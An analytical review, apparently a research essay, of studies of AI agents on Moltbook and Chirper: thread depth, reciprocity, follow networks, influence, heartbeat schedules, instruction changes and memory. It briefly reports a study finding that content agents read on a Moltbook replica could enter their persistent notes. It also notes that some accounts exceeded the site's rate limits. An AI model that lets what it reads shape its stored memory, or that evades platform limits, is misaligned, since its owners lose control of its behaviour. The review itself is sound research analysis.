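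Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and social media conversations to look for arguments. It found no argumentative relation in 64.6% of cases, support in 34.2%, rephrasing in 1.3% and conflict in 0.01%. They describe the 64.6% as having no connection in content, but a comment can be relevant to a post without arguing for or against it, as with the question "Have you tried this with checkers?" The figure for conflict is so low that the classifier may miss disagreement expressed in the polite style of most language models.

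Replies to comments appear to be more relevant than comments on posts. In *Interaction Theater*, nested replies had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.095 to the comment they answered, compared with 0.024 for direct comments and their posts. Only 27% of nested replies shared no content words with their parent, compared with 56% of direct comments. Length could explain the difference in similarity, since a reply and the comment above it are both short. It can't explain the difference in shared words, because a long post offers more words to match.

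### Depth and reciprocity without the copies

Removing duplicates could make threads look deeper or shallower. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 11.2% of comments are nested. If all the duplicates were direct comments, removing them would raise the nested share to 23%. The share wouldn't change if copying were equally common at every level, and it would fall if agents copied mostly in nested replies. Even in the most favorable case, only about 0.2% of the remaining comments would be at depth 3 or beyond, so removing duplicates wouldn't reveal many long conversations.

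Removing duplicated replies could also raise or lower reciprocity. Suppose a reply graph has 100 arrows, of which 10 belong to five mutual pairs, so that edge reciprocity is 10%. If another 40 arrows come from one agent that posted the same advertisement under posts by 40 others, none of which replied, removing them raises reciprocity to 10 out of 60, or 17%. But if the agents in the five mutual pairs only ever reply to each other with "this hits different", removing those replies reduces reciprocity to zero. An arrow disappears only if every reply it represents is a duplicate.

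Deleting a copied comment leaves any original reply to it without a parent, so that reply no longer has a correct depth. It would be safer to keep copied comments in the thread and count only the original comments at each depth. For reciprocity, researchers could rebuild the graph from original replies alone and publish the result beside the figure for all replies.

No study of Moltbook appears to have measured reply depth and reciprocity after removing duplicated text. Holtz removed duplicates before sorting messages by theme, to stop templates from inflating the counts, but he reports depth and reciprocity only for the full data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* comes closest by separating token posts from posts in ordinary language. It claims that the shallow threads and low reciprocity reported in earlier studies are much less pronounced without the token posts.

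The paper's own numbers don't support this. Across the whole dataset, 6.6% of comments are nested and 83.7% are on ordinary posts. Even if every nested comment were on an ordinary post, removing the token posts would raise the nested share only to 7.9%. The paper also gives a mean depth of 1.03, but with 6.6% of comments nested, the mean would have to be at least 1.066.

Reciprocity on the ordinary posts is 2.69%, and the weekly figures stay close to that up to the end of March. This is lower than the 3.3% that Zerhoudi and colleagues found with token posts included. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 2.69% comes from a graph that includes comments on posts but leaves out replies to comments, such as a poster's answers to commenters. Adding these nested replies might raise reciprocity more than removing the token posts did.

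## Repeating the measurements on Chirper

Moltbook's agents run on many different people's machines, so a low reply rate there could come from the language models, the owners' instructions or the site. On Chirper, one platform runs every character, which should make these causes easier to separate. But research on Chirper has mostly covered who follows whom and how similar their posts are, with little about replies.

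### What the platform decides

Chirper decides when each character acts, then prompts it to choose from its list of actions. Hashemi and Macy write that this process adds no bias toward any decision or content. Fadaei and colleagues write that the character sees only a small set of candidates, such as accounts to follow or posts to like, usually drawn from recent activity.

This makes a lack of replies harder to interpret. The post may have been dull, or the platform may never have shown it to another character. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, found no official documentation of how Chirper selects the content that characters see, so they could not tell what a character had read unless it commented.

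According to Fadaei and colleagues, a character's memory is a short text summary. It lets the character recall whether its past encounters with another character were broadly positive or negative, but not the full exchange. Two characters could therefore stay on good or bad terms across many threads.

Common ownership is probably a smaller problem on Chirper than on Moltbook. Coppolillo and colleagues count about 75,000 characters created by over 30,000 people, an average of at most 2.5 characters per person.

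### What the datasets contain

*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares Chirper with Mastodon, a social network for people, on posting behavior, abusive content and network structure. Three papers from 2026 use similar or larger collections.

| Source | Window | Agents | Messages | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | – | over 65,000 | 7.7 million posts | – |
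| Hashemi and Macy | April 2023–May 2024 | 32,000 | 7 million posts in English | over 1 million "interactions" |
| Fadaei and colleagues | 1 May 2023–28 April 2024 | 74,889 | over 140 million posts, comments and reposts | 1.6 million follows |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | – | about 75,000 | 10.42 million posts and comments | follows and likes |

The last two datasets cover almost the same number of agents, but one has 13 times as many messages. Reposts may explain part of the gap, since only Fadaei and colleagues mention them. For their main analysis, they kept 20,080 English-language agents with at least 100 posts each, and then only those agents' original English posts from the study year. That left 1,558,015 posts, an average of 78 per agent. Since this average is below 100, the posts counted toward the minimum must have included messages that the later filters removed, probably including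 many comments and reposts.

### Replies and repeated text

Hashemi and Macy's totals work out at about one interaction for every seven posts. This average doesn't show how many posts went unanswered, so it can't be read as a reply rate of 14%. Suppose 700 posts receive 100 interactions. If these are all replies to different posts, 600 posts (86%) are unanswered. If they are all replies to the same ten posts, 690 (98.6%) are unanswered. If they are all likes, all 700 are unanswered.

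Hashemi and Macy never define an interaction, but they seem to have counted follows. They report 223,713 pairs of agents that follow each other, which makes 447,426 follows. These are 42.8% of all follows in the network, so the total must be about 1.05 million, in line with "over 1 million interactions". If the interactions are follows, the one-in-seven average does not measure replies.

They did have data on comments, because they add each post's likes, views and comments into an engagement score. But they report only the combined score, and a post with no comments can score highly because of its views.

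Commenting seems to have been common. Coppolillo and colleagues studied whether agents that comment on toxic posts go on to write toxic comments. In one of their tests, 61% of agents had written at least one toxic comment, and some agents had commented on more than 150 posts. Some also commented repeatedly on the same post. But they paired each comment with the post it answered and didn't count how many comments got replies.

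An earlier paper by He and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024), covers Chirper's first 24 days. According to Fadaei and colleagues, it found that agents interact more with others that post in the same language. Hashemi and Macy describe its measure as a combination of likes, dislikes and comments, so this result doesn't isolate replies either.

None of the three 2026 papers reports the share of posts or comments that received a reply, the depth of threads, the reciprocity of replies or the share of duplicated text, so their results can't be compared with Moltbook's on those measures. Fadaei and colleagues' data provide some of what these measurements need, because they label every message as an original post, a comment or a repost. Rebuilding threads would also require a record of each comment's parent.

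A duplicate count on Chirper would depend heavily on reposts, which copy another agent's text by design. It would also need a way to find near-duplicates. Fadaei and colleagues print one agent's posts from a single week, most of them about preparing for a meeting with a company called Cathay Innovation. Three contain the phrase "push the boundaries", but no two posts are identical, so hashing would find no duplicates. They chose this example to illustrate something else, and it doesn't show how common such repetition is.

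### The follow network

In Hashemi and Macy's follow network, 42.8% of follows are returned, which means that 27.2% of connected pairs follow each other. They consider this reciprocity comparable to that of human networks, citing a 2014 study of Twitter. It is also more than twice the highest reply reciprocity measured on Moltbook, but following and replying are different behaviors.

If two characters follow each other in May 2023 and never interact again, a network built from all follows to date will still show them as a mutual pair a year later. A mutual follow takes only two actions, whereas ten replies in each direction take twenty, so repeated replies are much better evidence of a relationship.

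There is also direct evidence that follows on Chirper are a poor indicator of contact. Coppolillo and colleagues estimated what each agent had seen by assuming that agents see everything posted by the accounts they follow. They found no meaningful correlation between this estimate and the agents' likes or comments, though they give no figure. The result makes sense if the platform picks candidates from recent activity instead of from the accounts a character follows.

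Fadaei and colleagues found that follow reciprocity rose over the year and suggest that agents were gradually forming more stable mutual relations. Their data can't show stability, because characters can unfollow each other and the data don't record it. Each weekly network includes every follow made up to that date, so older follows are never removed and have had more time to be returned.

#### Agents with 10 to 25 links

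In many social networks, members become steadily rarer as their number of links rises. Chirper's follow network broadly fits this pattern, but Hashemi and Macy found unusually many agents with about 10 to 25 links. The excess appears for followers, accounts followed and mutual follows. They checked these agents for signs of removed accounts, programmed bots or platform rules, found none, and suggest that language models follow accounts differently from people.

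The bulge seems to have developed over time. Fadaei and colleagues saw something close to the usual pattern until about the middle of the year, and later a broad peak at intermediate numbers of links. They point to limits on attention and capacity, which often have this effect as networks grow. The platform's menu could also produce a peak if it offered most characters a similar number of accounts to follow, but neither paper tests this.

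#### Whether Chirper is a small world

In a small-world network, an agent's contacts tend to be connected to each other, yet any two agents are only a few steps apart. Hashemi and Macy found an average distance of 3.00 steps in the follow network, compared with 2.95 in a random network where each agent has the same number of links. For mutual follows, the distances were 3.44 and 3.22. They conclude that Chirper has no clear small-world pattern.

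These distances don't support that conclusion, because small-world networks normally have paths about as short as those of random networks. They differ from random networks in having higher clustering, so the relevant comparison is between Chirper's clustering and that of random networks. Hashemi and Macy compare it with Facebook's and Twitter's instead. Fadaei and colleagues compared it with random networks and found it consistently higher, so the follow network may well be a small world.

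### Similarity within groups

To measure similarity, Hashemi and Macy computed an embedding for every post and averaged each agent's embeddings. They used a program to divide the follow network into communities, then compared each agent with the members of its own community and with 100 random agents outside it. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to the outside agents. The result isn't circular, because the program found the communities from follows alone. But the paper doesn't give the underlying similarities, so the ratio could come from values of 0.61 and 0.50 or of 0.12 and 0.10.

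Hashemi and Macy also report that agents are 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents. Their appendix shows that this figure is the average similarity between an agent and those it follows, divided by its average similarity to those it doesn't, so it is not a ratio of probabilities. An agent with an average similarity of 0.38 to those it follows and 0.20 to those it doesn't would have a ratio of about 1.9, but we can't infer from this how likely it is to follow any given account.

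The paper presents the 1.91 as evidence that agents were already similar when one followed the other. To show this, the comparison would have to use only posts written before the follow. The paper defines an agent's embedding as the average over its posts and mentions no cutoff date. If the average includes the whole year's posts, some of the similarity may have developed after the follow.

The results on politics are harder to interpret. Hashemi and Macy identified 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents with clear leanings and report a polarization score of 0.78, well above the 0.33–0.42 of human networks. The score measures how far an agent's followers lean to one side, from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (all on one side). But 84% of these agents are liberal, so even random following would produce a score of about 0.69.

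Two other measures of political sorting disagree. Follows between liberals and conservatives were only 0.34 times as common as expected, but assortativity, which is 0 if agents ignore politics when following and 1 if they only follow their own side, was 0.13. With two groups, a ratio of 0.34 should give an assortativity of 0.66 if both measures use the same expected number of follows. The expected numbers may differ, for example because only one allows for conservatives having fewer links overall. The strength of political sorting on Chirper therefore remains unclear.

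### Influence or a shared cause

The average similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold over a year in Hashemi and Macy's data. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the average must have started below 0.17. The growth was significant both for agents with a backstory and for the 4,805 without one, so similar backstories can't explain it. Hashemi and Macy say the growth is consistent with social influence, but they call their study descriptive rather than causal.

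A change of language model could have the same effect. Fadaei and colleagues report that Chirper moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023. In Coppolillo and colleagues' data, the open-source Nous-Capybara-1.9 produced 48% of the content and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 34.7%. If many characters switched to the same model, their posts could become more alike even if they never read one another's posts.

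Exactly which models Chirper used, and when, is uncertain. Fadaei and colleagues also write that Chirper primarily used Claude 3.7 during their study, but that model came out in February 2025, ten months after their data end. Coppolillo and colleagues' list contains no version of Claude.

Shared topics are another possible cause. Characters can look up what is trending, so thousands of them may write about the same subject in the same week. Hashemi and Macy report that the hashtags #AIRights and #KillAllHumans both peaked around July 2023 and March 2024, although 1,833 agents used the first and only 91 used the second. The similar timing despite this difference suggests that something affected the whole site, such as the July model change or a general rise in posting.

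The three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Agents with no connection | Timing of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Influence between connected agents | little change | follows the length of the connection |
| Change of model | also become more alike | same dates across the site |
| Shared trending topics | also become more alike | rises and falls with each topic |

Hashemi and Macy plot similarity against the length of the connection but show no matching curve for unconnected agents. If similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.30 for connected pairs and from 0.04 to 0.24 for unconnected pairs, both would have grown sixfold and there would be little sign of influence. Influence would be much more plausible if similarity between unconnected pairs had stayed at 0.04.

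The early part of the curve includes pairs from the whole period, while the end includes only the oldest pairs. This is because the data cover about 13 months, so two agents can have a year-long connection only if one followed the other in Chirper's first weeks. Those oldest pairs all went through the model change in July. Separate curves for pairs that connected in different months would show whether similarity rose with time together or on particular dates.

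Other results from the paper have the same problem. An AI-text detector found Chirper's posts easier to identify over time. Hashemi and Macy attribute this to agents reinforcing one another's style, but it could also be due to new models that write more recognizable text. Adding information about an agent's neighbors improved predictions of its attitude toward humans (from 80.1 to 83.3 on a 100-point accuracy measure called F1) and of its political leaning (from 64.2 to 69.2). The same improvement would appear if agents followed others like themselves but did not influence one another.

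#### A year of following and gendered language

Fadaei and colleagues offer a better test, but of only one trait. Each week, GPT-4o-mini scored every agent's posts from 0 for the most masculine language to 100 for the most feminine. In all 52 weeks, agents that followed one another had more similar scores than chance would produce. The comparison networks kept each agent's number of followers and number of accounts followed, so popularity alone can't explain the similarity.

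They then separated the effect of agents choosing to follow similar accounts from the effect of agents becoming similar. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%, so early similarity between agents came at least partly from their choice of whom to follow. The preference for similar accounts then disappeared, and in weeks 17–32 agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts with different scores. The preference returned toward the end of the year.

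To detect influence, Fadaei and colleagues tested whether an agent's score moved toward the previous week's average among the accounts it followed. Their model subtracts each agent's usual score and anything that affected all agents equally in a given week, such as a site-wide model change. Because an agent and the accounts it follows can influence each other at the same time, they also ran a version that predicts those accounts' scores from the accounts they follow in turn.

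Both versions showed significant influence in weeks 33–48, roughly mid-December 2023 to the end of March 2024. In the second version, an increase of one standard deviation in the followed accounts' average moved an agent's score by 0.07 standard deviations in weeks 33–40 and 0.25 in weeks 41–48. This version showed no significant influence in other periods.

The July model change can't explain an effect that appeared in December. A later model change could, if it affected only some characters and those characters tended to follow one another. The weekly adjustment wouldn't fully remove the effect of such a change, because it removes only what affects everyone equally. Chirper used a pool of models, so this is possible. Topics popular in one part of the network could also make connected agents change in similar ways.

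The study is still the best evidence that connections on Chirper had some lasting association with behavior. Fadaei and colleagues recalculated the scores each week, so the similarity late in the year isn't just left over from when one agent followed the other. But the scores measure writing style, and two agents can write alike without exchanging a message.

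## Tracing the pattern to schedules, instructions and memory

On Moltbook, a new post often gets comments within seconds, but few agents come back to continue the exchange. One possible cause is the heartbeat, the schedule on which an OpenClaw program visits the site. Moltbook's instructions, the agents' memory and the departure of most agents may also contribute.

### One heartbeat

OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's computer or server. By default, it wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour if the owner signs in with an Anthropic account, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). At each wake-up, it prompts the language model to go through a checklist and report anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed code and the owner sees no message.

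Installing Moltbook's skill adds a visit to this checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. The agent looks up when it last visited Moltbook. If at least 30 minutes have passed, it continues.
2. It downloads a second checklist from Moltbook's server.
3. It works through that checklist. It reads the feed, may comment on a post and may write a post of its own.
4. It saves the time of the visit and stops.

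The 30 minutes is a minimum gap between visits, not a fixed schedule. An agent that wakes once an hour visits at most once an hour, and an agent on a laptop can't visit while the laptop is off.

Suppose agent A publishes its question about board games at 12:00 and stops. Agent B wakes 20 seconds later, finds the question at the top of the feed, comments on it and stops too. At 12:30, A wakes and reads the feed again. In the week before 25 February, agents published about 12,000 posts a day, or about 250 every half hour. If A reads only the 25 newest posts, it won't see its own. It comments on another post, and B's comment goes unanswered unless another agent replies.

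Heartbeats can also explain why first comments arrive so fast. If 10,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes at unrelated times, more than five wake every second on average. A post can therefore get a comment within seconds even though each agent visits only twice an hour.

Scheduled visits are a poor explanation for the fast replies to comments. If an agent replied at its next scheduled visit, the wait could be anything up to the full interval between visits. With a four-hour interval, only about 2% of such replies would come within five minutes, but 98% of the replies in Eziz's data came that quickly. Most must have come from agents that happened to be running already or from programs that watched the site continuously.

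### From four hours to thirty minutes

Eziz notes that early commentators, including Scott Alexander, wrote that agents checked Moltbook about every four hours. The interval in the steps above is 30 minutes because Moltbook later shortened it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine and dated the change to 5 February 2026.

Holtz's and Eziz's data end before that date, so they describe agents on the four-hour interval. Most of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data come from after it. Most threads were flat in both periods, so most did not become conversations even when agents visited up to eight times as often.

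The switch may have been gradual. Each agent writes the interval into the checklist on its owner's machine when it installs the skill, so one that joined in January could have kept its four-hour rule until it received the new version.

### Looking for the schedule in the timestamps

If heartbeats drive activity on Moltbook, comment times might show a rhythm. Eziz looked for one in 220,461 comments from 2 to 4 February, just before the heartbeat interval changed. He placed each comment on a clock face whose hand goes around once every four hours, then measured how closely the comments clustered. The result was 0.03 on a scale from 0, where comments are spread evenly around the clock, to 1, where they all fall at the same point.

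With so many comments, any value above about 0.004 would be statistically significant, so the significance of the 0.03 doesn't mean it is large. A separate search for a four-hour cycle in the number of comments also found no clear peak.

However, agents can keep perfect schedules without producing a shared rhythm. Suppose four agents each comment every four hours, starting at noon, 1 p.m., 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. Each agent alone would score 1, but the group would score 0 because together they produce one comment every hour.

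Real agents' schedules should be similarly staggered, because they depend on when owners started the programs. About 800 equally active agents with exact four-hour schedules and random starting times would score about 0.03 on average. Eziz's result is good evidence that agents did not visit Moltbook in unison, but it can't show whether each one kept to a schedule. He acknowledges this limit, which exists because his data don't record individual heartbeats.

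#### The timing of individual agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues chose the 100 most active agents among those that wrote something in the last two days of the data, and measured the gaps between each agent's consecutive posts or comments. For each agent they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, and is 0 if all the gaps are equal. They called an agent irregular if its coefficient was 0.7 or above, and 99 of the 100 were irregular.

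This doesn't rule out heartbeats, because an agent may write several comments per visit. If it wakes every 30 minutes and writes three comments ten seconds apart, the gaps are 10, 10 and 1,780 seconds. Their coefficient of variation is 1.4, so the agent counts as irregular even though it wakes on a fixed schedule. Measuring from the start of one visit to the start of the next would avoid the problem.

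The shortest gaps are stronger evidence of scripts. About 26% of the 545,833 gaps lasted less than a second, and one agent acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. A language model normally takes longer than that to write a comment, so the programs behind these accounts were probably sending prepared text or running many copies of a model at once.

These 100 agents produced only about 7% of all posts and comments. Scripts may therefore explain some of the most active accounts, while ordinary heartbeats may explain much of the rest.

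*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) avoids the problem of several comments per visit by timing only posts. It treats a coefficient of variation below 0.5 as a sign of automatic scheduling, and departures from a regular rhythm as a sign that a person prompted the agent. But Zerhoudi and colleagues treat irregular timing as a sign of automation. These interpretations conflict, so irregular timing is weak evidence of whether a person or software controls an agent.

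#### Daily cycles

Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They take this as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively instead of leaving them to work alone. The cycle suggests that owners' habits matter, but unattended agents could also produce it. Many owners may switch their computers off at night, and OpenClaw has a setting that restricts heartbeats to chosen hours.

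*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that all 20 of the most active agents it examined were more active at some hours than others. Several wrote mostly within two to six hours of the day, and the busy hours varied from agent to agent. Some of this unevenness may reflect short records, since the paper included agents with as little as 24 hours between their first and last actions. Even so, agents active at different times of day have fewer chances to reply to each other while a thread is still going.

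### When Moltbook changed its instructions

Because agents download Moltbook's checklist again at each visit, a change to it can reach thousands of them within hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 27 archived copies of the skill, 12 of the checklist and two of the site's rules, all saved between 30 January and 5 March. They identified six changes and compared activity in the week before each with activity in the week after, though only four days of data followed the last change.

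| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Interval cut from four hours to 30 minutes | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limit of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new submolt in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per new agent |
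| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in m/general | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Math puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies to activity on one's own posts as first priority | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits changed agents' behavior immediately, while agents ignored advice until it became a step in the checklist. For example, the skill had recommended upvoting good posts, but the checklist had no step for it until March.

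The conclusion is plausible, but before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence for it. Moltbook changed the instructions for everyone, which left no comparison group, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons. The changes were also so close together that the week after 5 February includes the limits of 8 February, and the week after 25 February includes the new checklist.

#### Three of the effects

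The fall in commented posts after 5 February may not mean that more frequent visits made agents less responsive. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the number of posts grew faster than agents could comment on them, but the week after the change also includes 9 February, when 96% of posts were token transactions. Such posts rarely get comments whatever the heartbeat interval.

The limits of 8 February can't explain most of the fall in new agents' first-day activity, even though their effect seems the clearest. Average posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, while average comments fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit of 20. The limit could have lowered the average that much only if at most 2% of new agents had been writing almost all the comments. A change in who was joining is more likely, since the number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629 and many of them may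 have existed only to publish token posts. The average of 3.57 posts also exceeds the limit of three, so some accounts must have gotten around it.

The cryptocurrency rule has a similar problem. Crypto posts in m/general fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts fell by about 79%, which a rule against cryptocurrency can't explain. The rule may have had some effect later, because the crypto share was down to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, but the share then rebounded to 53.1%.

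#### Limits and advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues found no visible effect from the comment limit of 31 January, although it should have been the simplest example of a hard constraint. They suggest that the rapid arrival of new agents hid the effect. Moltbook may also have failed to enforce the limit. The agent with 58,995 actions could have written at most 4,000 comments in 40 days under the limit, so it far exceeded the limit unless nearly all its actions were posts.

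Some of the changes that Zerhoudi and colleagues count as hard constraints were only sentences in an instruction file, including the cryptocurrency rule and a line in the March checklist against posting just because some time had passed. Any effect they had would be evidence that agents follow clear prohibitions, which is different from a server refusing their posts.

The evidence that checklist steps affect agents' behavior is also weak. After upvoting became a checklist step, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

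For reply depth, the most relevant change is the March instruction to reply to activity on one's own posts. After that change, the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. It should have risen if authors had stayed away only because returning wasn't on the checklist.

This is a weak test too, because it covers only four days and the crawler missed some of the nested comments where authors would reply. The archive first captured the new checklist on 5 March, so the new instructions may already have been in effect on some of the "before" days. The deeper threads that De Marzo and colleagues found over eight months would fit a delayed effect, but their figure doesn't show when those threads occurred.

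Zerhoudi and colleagues blame the missing checklist step in one passage for post authors' failure to return. In another, they blame the language models because the problem persisted through all six changes. Only the last change was meant to fix this problem, so its persistence through the first five is weak evidence that the models are responsible. Moltbook could test the instruction by giving the new checklist to a random half of agents and comparing how often authors in each half return.

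### An experiment with thirteen agents

In May 2026, Wilson, Dang and colleagues published *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a study in which they ran 13 of their own OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and varied the agents' settings. Each agent was scheduled to visit every 20 minutes for a week, which gave about 400 sessions per agent.

The control agent used OpenClaw's default settings and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model. Four others differed from it only in their personality file, four only in their language model, and four only in their operating rules, which set how freely the agents could act and whether they kept a memory.

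All 13 used the same checklist. On each visit, the agent had to check its notifications and reply to any comments on its own posts. It then read the 25 newest posts and commented on three that interested it. After that, it upvoted what it liked, followed agents it had upvoted several times, wrote a post if it had something to say, and saved the time of the visit.

| What varied | Agents | Average words per message | Question marks per 100 sentences | Submolts used |
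|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 1 | 92 | 7.8 | 8 |
| Personality file | 4 | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23.4 | 4 to 9 |
| Language model | 4 | 96 to 216 | 0 to 2.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Autonomy and memory | 4 | 66 to 93 | 5.0 to 18.6 | 4 to 11 |

The personality file had the largest effect on length. An agent called Oracle, instructed to speak rarely, averaged nine words per message, while Explainer averaged 261. Contrarian asked the most questions and used the most phrases of disagreement, as intended. These differences are large and in the expected direction, so they are probably real. Smaller differences are less certain, because each setting had only one agent and two agents with identical settings might also have differed.

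The study doesn't show whether instructing agents to answer comments makes them do so. Wilson and colleagues don't report reply rates, thread depths or reciprocity, and every agent had the same instruction, so there was no group without it for comparison.

An agent using the checklist could follow the instruction perfectly and still write mostly direct comments. With three comments on other agents' posts per visit, 400 visits would give 1,200 direct comments. If its own posts received 100 comments in the week and it answered every one, only 100 of its 1,300 comments (7.7%) would be nested.

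The instruction also covers only comments on an agent's own posts. If B comments on A's post, A follows its checklist and replies at depth 2. The instruction doesn't cover B's next comment, at depth 3, because the post isn't B's. B would continue the exchange only if it also treated the notification of A's reply as something to answer. If every agent followed the instruction literally, a site could therefore have many replies at depth 2 and few conversations that go deeper.

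### What agents remember

Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents keep no memory from one session to the next. If so, B could recognize A the next day only from what was on the page. But OpenClaw has memory features, and whether an agent uses them depends on its settings.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of memory in OpenClaw. The first is the current session, which contains the conversation so far and which the language model reads before it acts. When the session gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary. The second is a set of note files on the owner's computer, which remain when a new session begins. The agent can write to these files on its own initiative or when its owner asks.

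By default, heartbeats run in the same session as the owner's conversations, so what an agent reads on Moltbook at noon can still be in its session at 12:30. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw on a replica of Moltbook and found that material agents read during heartbeats could enter their note files and persist into later sessions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' statement is therefore too general, although it may be true of many agents. An owner can schedule visits with a separate OpenClaw feature that starts each task in its own session, so only the notes carry over. A script that posts prepared text needs no memory. A change to OpenClaw proposed in February would also have removed from the session record any heartbeats that produced nothing to report. No study has measured how many Moltbook agents save notes about the site.

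#### Remembering a partner

An agent whose memory works can still fail to remember a particular partner. For agent A to recognize agent B the next day, A must have saved something about their exchange along with B's name, must come across B again, and must have the note in its context when deciding what to write. Moltbook's heartbeat instructions only require an agent to save the time of its visit, while Chirper stores a summary of a character's past encounters.

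Even with a perfect memory, A might rarely meet B again. If A reads the 25 newest posts every 30 minutes, it sees 1,200 posts a day. If the network gets 12,000 posts a day, that is about 10% of them, so A would see a post from B about once every ten days if B posts daily. Following B or checking notifications would make a meeting more likely.

Repeated contact doesn't prove that agents remember each other. Agent B may comment on agent A's posts every day because it follows A, and A may answer because replying to comments is on its checklist. They would then exchange messages for weeks even if neither remembered the other.

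Wilson and colleagues tested two agents with memory and two without, but the results are hard to interpret. Of the two agents that had to check each action before taking it, the one without memory used 11 submolts and the one with memory used four. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form habits. But of the two agents that could act freely, the one with memory used more submolts, eight compared with five.

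The two agents without memory may also have had some. Wilson and colleagues erased these agents' files after each session and had them treat every visit as a fresh start, but also write that OpenClaw kept one continuing session for each agent. If that included these two, they could still have had access to earlier conversations.

A better test would give many agents, with and without notes, the same posts to choose from and count how often each replies to earlier partners compared with strangers. Hiding the names on half the posts would show whether the agents were recognizing a partner or responding to a familiar topic.

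### Agents that stop writing

Remembering a partner is of little use if the partner has stopped writing. Zerhoudi and colleagues count agents as stopped if they wrote nothing in the last two days of the data, which end on 9 March. This was true of 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments. Elsewhere they give 96.5% without saying which agents it covers. That figure may be higher because it includes agents with fewer than five posts or comments, many of which probably tried the site once and left.

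The two-day cutoff gives a higher figure than a longer cutoff would. An agent that writes once a week has a 71% chance of being silent in any given two days, so it would usually count as stopped even if it never left. The March checklist may also have raised the figure. It told agents not to post just because time had passed, and agents that followed this rule could have kept visiting without writing anything.

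Most of the 92.7% probably did leave, though. The largest group of stopped agents last wrote around 1 or 2 February, more than a month before the data ended, so they would also count as stopped with a two-week cutoff. De Marzo and colleagues found that weekly activity fell by more than a factor of ten after its peak, so most of these agents can't have returned later.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with Reddit communities, which keep roughly 50–60% of new users beyond the first week, but the two figures measure different things. An agent that wrote every day for a month and stopped on 5 March counts as lost in their data but would count as kept in the Reddit figure. A fair comparison would require following each new agent and checking whether it was still writing a week after its first message.

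Turnover can explain why few pairs of agents meet again weeks later, but it doesn't explain shallow threads well. Most threads end within a few hours, while many of the agents that wrote in them are still active.

### Feed ranking, rate limits and model habits

Eziz points out that the same reply pattern could come from how Moltbook ranks posts, how it limits agents, or how programs batch their actions. His data can't separate these causes.

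Ranking matters because an agent can reply only to what it sees. Moltbook's feeds list posts by popularity or age, so an agent that starts there sees posts before comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that position also matters within threads, because the first comment received the most replies 17.5% of the time. But they don't report thread sizes for this result, and in a thread with six comments, each would receive the most replies about 17% of the time by chance. A proper test would record which posts and comments each agent loaded, or show them in random order.

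Rate limits could reduce replies if agents use their allowance on new posts first. An agent that may write 100 comments a day and visits 48 times has about two comments per visit. The limit might explain some missing replies, but only if Moltbook enforced it. From 25 February, the puzzles could also hide replies. Wilson and colleagues note that a comment stays invisible if the agent fails the puzzle or answers too late. The puzzles came too late to explain the shallow threads of the first week.

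Language models may also write comments that leave little to answer. The agreeable tone on Moltbook persisted through all six instruction changes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it to the models. But none of the changes they describe was about tone, so there was no reason to expect them to affect it.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that owners can alter some of these habits through an agent's personality file. Oracle and Contrarian both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in that file, but Oracle asked no questions and Contrarian asked 23 per 100 sentences. The model may also matter, since the control, also on Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked about eight questions per 100 sentences, while the agent using OpenAI's GPT 5.4 asked none. These differences could affect how many replies an agent gets, because a question invites an answer.

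## Judging whether factions could exist

The definition of a faction gives five tests, and a group has to pass all of them.

| Test | Evidence that a group passes |
|---|---|
| Enough contact | Replies connect the members, directly or through other members |
| Mutual, repeated contact | Members answer one another, and do so again in later threads |
| Closed contact | Members reply to one another more than to outsiders |
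| Stable membership | Mostly the same agents make up the group weeks later |
| Opposition | Members argue against, vote against or obstruct the same outsiders |

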